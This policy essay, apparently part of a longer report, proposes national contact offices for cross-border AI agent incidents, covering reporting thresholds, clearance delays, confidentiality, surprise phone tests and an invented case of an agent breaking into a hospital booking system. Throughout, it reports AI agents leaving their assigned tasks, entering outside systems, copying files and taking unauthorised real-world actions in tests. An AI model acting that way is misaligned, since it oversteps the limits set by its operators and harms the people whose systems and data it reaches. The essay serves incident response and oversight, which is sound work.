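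The duty officer also needs specialists who can read an agent's logs. One of their first tasks would be to find out whether anybody told the agent to do what it did. In October 2026 three American agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that breaks its operator's rules or safeguards. As the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, an action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker planted the instruction in something the agent read. An intrusion may look the same to the victim either way, but the victim's government should look for a criminal if an attacker instructed the agent and for a developer if nobody did.

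One reason to name these specialists in advance is that many focal points in WHO's exercises did not email other sectors about unfamiliar events. This is moderate evidence, since they may have telephoned instead. The specialists also need legal powers as well as expertise. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that many of China's most skilled specialists work in research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models or logs, so the office must be able to lend its experts its own powers. Several countries could also share a pool of experts, but they would have to show each other sensitive logs.

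### Reports from developers

Developers should have to report within 24 hours of discovering that an agent has entered a system outside its task. If the agent or anything it left behind may still be active, they should have to report by telephone immediately. The 24 hours should start at discovery, as in California, not when the developer decides that an incident has occurred.

The reporting threshold has to be lower than in current American state laws. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the definitions in California, New York and Illinois law. It also describes how Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

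But a low threshold could overwhelm the duty officer with reports. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that advanced agents had taken 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of 122 test runs, according to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* in Eurasia Review. Investigators found no resulting harm. Testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards, so the rate does not apply to ordinary products. Still, an officer who took 19 urgent calls about harmless events might treat the twentieth too casually. Developers could instead report near misses in a monthly batch. The article suggests that each record include the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment measures and the effects.

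Focal points show that an international deadline does little if information can be held up indefinitely at lower levels, and this applies to AI too. They are weak evidence of how developers will behave, because a company that reports its own agent may risk a fine or a lawsuit, while a hospital that reports a patient usually doesn't. Alternatively, regulators could receive the reports and forward urgent ones, as they do in the EU's system. Developers wouldn't have to report twice, but the information would have to pass through an additional office.

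### First notices, answers and confidentiality

The office should be able to send another government a short first notice without prior clearance. The notice would give the time of the incident, the affected address, what the agent did, whether it is still running, and a number to call. It would not assign blame or describe the software flaw in enough detail for others to exploit it. The foreign ministry and the security agencies would receive a copy at the same time, and could clear the longer message that follows.

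Many focal points need other ministries' clearance before they can report, and describe this as a difficulty. This is only moderate evidence that an AI contact office should be able to report without clearance, because no study has measured how much time that saves a focal point. Ministries may have even more reason to hold back news about AI incidents, because it can embarrass an important company or reveal what its models can do. A cautious government could instead require one named official's approval, with automatic release after an hour.

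The office needs separate deadlines for acknowledging incoming questions and for answering them. It might acknowledge a message within one hour, send its first facts within 24 hours, and give a fuller answer within 72. WHO's published response rate does not separate acknowledgements from answers, which is a strong reason for an AI office to count them separately. These deadlines are only a judgement, although most focal points in the Americas have answered a test email within an hour.

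Specifying the minimum an answer must contain would also help. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but that the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. A simpler alternative is to keep a single 24-hour limit and count a reply only if it contains at least one new fact or states what the contact office has checked.

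Governments must agree on confidentiality before they exchange any messages. In the 2019 survey, one of the focal points' main worries was how WHO would use their information. Network addresses and signs of intrusion should reach everyone who can use them to protect a system. The names of the victim and the developer could stay with the receiving office until an agreed date. A fixed date would give the sender more certainty than the conditions in Article 11 of the IHR. Details of an unrepaired flaw should go only to those repairing it. The survey shows that officials worry about disclosure, but not that clearer terms would make them report sooner. Governments that distrust each other could use an intermediary that removes names before passing messages on.

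### Surprise telephone tests

A partner country's office should call each AI contact office at random hours, ask the person who answers for a name and a call-back, and record how long both take. The results should be public. PAHO's tests found focal points that it could not fully reach even though their governments had confirmed the contact details that year, and the Western Pacific offices missed many calls even in exercises they knew about. These findings strongly support testing AI contact offices, which can fail in exactly the same way.

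Monthly tests are worth the extra effort because quarterly tests can miss an unreliable office. An office that answers 64% of calls has a 17% chance (0.64⁴) of passing all four quarterly tests in a year, but only about a 0.5% chance of passing twelve monthly tests. Even an office that answers 95% of calls would pass all twelve only 54% of the time, so a single failure should not count against an office.

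Publishing each country's results may embarrass governments into fixing their rosters. It may also make them refuse to take part, or show an attacker which offices don't respond at night. A milder alternative is to send each country its own results, as PAHO does, and publish only regional totals.

### A break-in on a Friday night

An invented case shows which steps of a response take time. A developer in country A is testing an agent. At 10 p.m. on Friday, the agent leaves its assigned task, enters a hospital group's booking system in country B, and installs a program that copies patient files to an outside server. The developer can stop the agent, but only the hospital group can stop the program. Both countries are in the same time zone.

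The table uses assumed delays to compare an office that may send a first notice on its own authority with two that need clearance from three ministries. For one of those two, the ministries have officials on call, but one official wants to speak to the developer's lawyers before agreeing. For the other, one ministry works only on weekdays.

| Step | Assumed delay | First notice without clearance | Clearance by officials on call | Clearance in office hours |
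|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the system | – | Friday 22:00 | Friday 22:00 | Friday 22:00 |
| The developer's monitoring raises an alarm | 1 hour | Friday 23:00 | Friday 23:00 | Friday 23:00 |
| Engineers stop the agent and trace the address to country B | 2 hours | Saturday 01:00 | Saturday 01:00 | Saturday 01:00 |
| The developer telephones A's office | 1 hour | Saturday 02:00 | Saturday 02:00 | Saturday 02:00 |
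| The duty officer and an expert write the notice | 30 minutes | Saturday 02:30 | Saturday 02:30 | Saturday 02:30 |
| Ministries clear it and A's office sends it | None, 12 hours or 55.5 hours | Saturday 02:30 | Saturday 14:30 | Monday 10:00 |
| B's office answers and finds the hospital group | 1 hour | Saturday 03:30 | Saturday 15:30 | Monday 11:00 |
| The hospital group disconnects the server | 3 hours | Saturday 06:30 | Saturday 18:30 | Monday 14:00 |
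| Time since the break-in | | 8.5 hours | 20.5 hours | 64 hours |

If we also assume that the program copies 2,000 files an hour, it copies 17,000 files in the first case, 41,000 in the second and 128,000 in the third. In the second case, the office has officials on call and sends its message 12.5 hours after the developer's report. This would comfortably meet a 24-hour limit, but the hospital group would still lose 24,000 more files than in the first case.

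The first notice could be short. A's office would tell B's that an AI agent run by a company in A had entered a server at a certain address, that the company had stopped the agent, that a program might still be running there, and that nobody yet knew what it had copied. The cleared message on Saturday afternoon might add the company's logs and a list of affected files. B's office would want the logs and the list, but it could start looking for the server with only the address.

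The gap between the columns is the assumed clearance time. If three ministries could answer within an hour, the first notice would save one hour. Other delays can matter more. If nobody answers B's telephone and an official first reads the email at eight on Saturday morning, the hospital group disconnects the server at noon, 14 hours after the break-in. If the developer waits 29 days before telling anyone, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, saving 12 hours on clearance makes little difference. The power to send a first notice is therefore most useful to an office that already receives prompt reports and whose partner answers the telephone.

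### Whether the office would have anything to pass on

Developers hold most of the facts about AI incidents. Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry" in which, for most kinds of incident, almost nobody outside the developer can see the early signs, and the developer has the least reason to report them. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, see the same problem in the planned channel between Washington and Beijing, because neither country's companies provide the information it would carry. The White House accord that leading developers signed in September 2026 does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines. A separate government group, the Super Intelligence Force, is developing reporting mechanisms but is not a regulator.

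This is a serious objection to any office without a reporting law behind it, but it is less serious for a country that suffers the harm. The hospital group might notice the intrusion before the developer does, and B's government would then need somebody in country A to question the company. Without an AI contact office there, B's government would have to go through an embassy or the company's public mailbox.

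Security agencies may also hold facts about an incident. Gomez and colleagues found that a Russian influence campaign left no signal in any developer's systems; intelligence services and journalists discovered it. But agencies may refuse to share what they know, because some AI incidents will be their own operations or will involve a software flaw they want to keep using. The office can ask them about an incident's effects without asking how they learned of it. For example, the address of an infected server can help a neighbouring country even if the agency doesn't explain how it found the server. The office's mandate should also state publicly that it does not report the state's own secret operations, so that other governments do not mistake its silence for an assurance. No contact office will be able to do much more than this. Health focal points offer little reassurance here, because governments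 rarely see an outbreak on their own territory as an asset.

### Whether anyone abroad would receive it

No international body does for AI what WHO does for health. The United Nations has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy, and a panel of 40 scientists, whose first report appeared on 1 July 2026 (UN News, 2026), but neither is an emergency contact point.

National offices can begin work without an international headquarters. Health focal points already write to each other more often than they notify WHO. An agreed format is more urgent than a headquarters, because 20 countries negotiating separate terms with each other would need 190 agreements. Chatham House, the London think tank, suggests that the UN's office for digital technology could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before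 taking action* proposes that a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies start building an international agency. Even rivals can start with a line of communication. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the United States and China planned theirs without a formal AI agreement.

Direct contact between national offices has limits, though. WHO can ask a silent government what is happening, send its own staff to the ministry, and warn every other state at once. In a network of national offices, the office that first hears of an incident could warn all the others, but the network would have no good substitute for WHO's inquiries and staff visits.

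### Speed, mistakes and cost

The 24-hour limit borrowed from public health should be an outer limit for incidents that are over. Incidents still under way should prompt an immediate telephone call, because an agent can do its damage in minutes. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) warns companies that AI is shortening the time they have to respond. American nuclear rules already vary the reporting deadline by severity. Only the developer's and the victim's own controls can stop the first minutes of an attack, but a notice sent within hours still helps with stolen passwords, hidden programs and unrepaired flaws, which remain dangerous for days or weeks.

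Early notices will sometimes be wrong. In the Friday-night case, the address might belong to a cloud company whose affected customer is in a third country. A's office would then have to correct its notice, and B's duty officer would have been woken unnecessarily. A false alarm does more harm if the hospital group disconnects a healthy server. The notice should therefore separate what the office knows from what it suspects, and leave the decision to disconnect to people who can inspect the system. The IHR similarly let a state consult WHO before it knows whether an event is notifiable. Partners will start to ignore an office that is often wrong, so the office should publish how many notices it withdraws.

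Small states may lack both the experts and the staff for a duty roster. Most host no major developer, so they would mainly receive warnings. To act on these, they need an officer who answers the telephone and knows how to reach the country's hospitals, banks and power companies at night. They can borrow expertise from neighbours or a regional centre, but authority is harder to borrow because a foreign duty officer cannot order a hospital to disconnect its server.

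Using existing cybersecurity offices may be the cheapest way to meet all these demands. They already do much of the work. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has warned organisations more than 4,300 times since late 2022 that they were under attack, according to Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*. But in the same article, two Yale law students complain that victims of AI-driven attacks still have no good answer about whom to call.

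For most countries, it would be sensible to give the task to the cybersecurity centre rather than set up a new agency. But simply adding the task to the centre's duties would not be enough. Services Australia had a round-the-clock cybersecurity centre and still treated the Medicare breach as an ordinary software problem. The American practices of October 2026 also list control incidents that are not break-ins, such as an agent that operates machinery or makes payments without authorisation. The centre would need experts on AI agents, a legal right to developers' reports, and permission to warn a foreign government before ministries at home have agreed on the wording.
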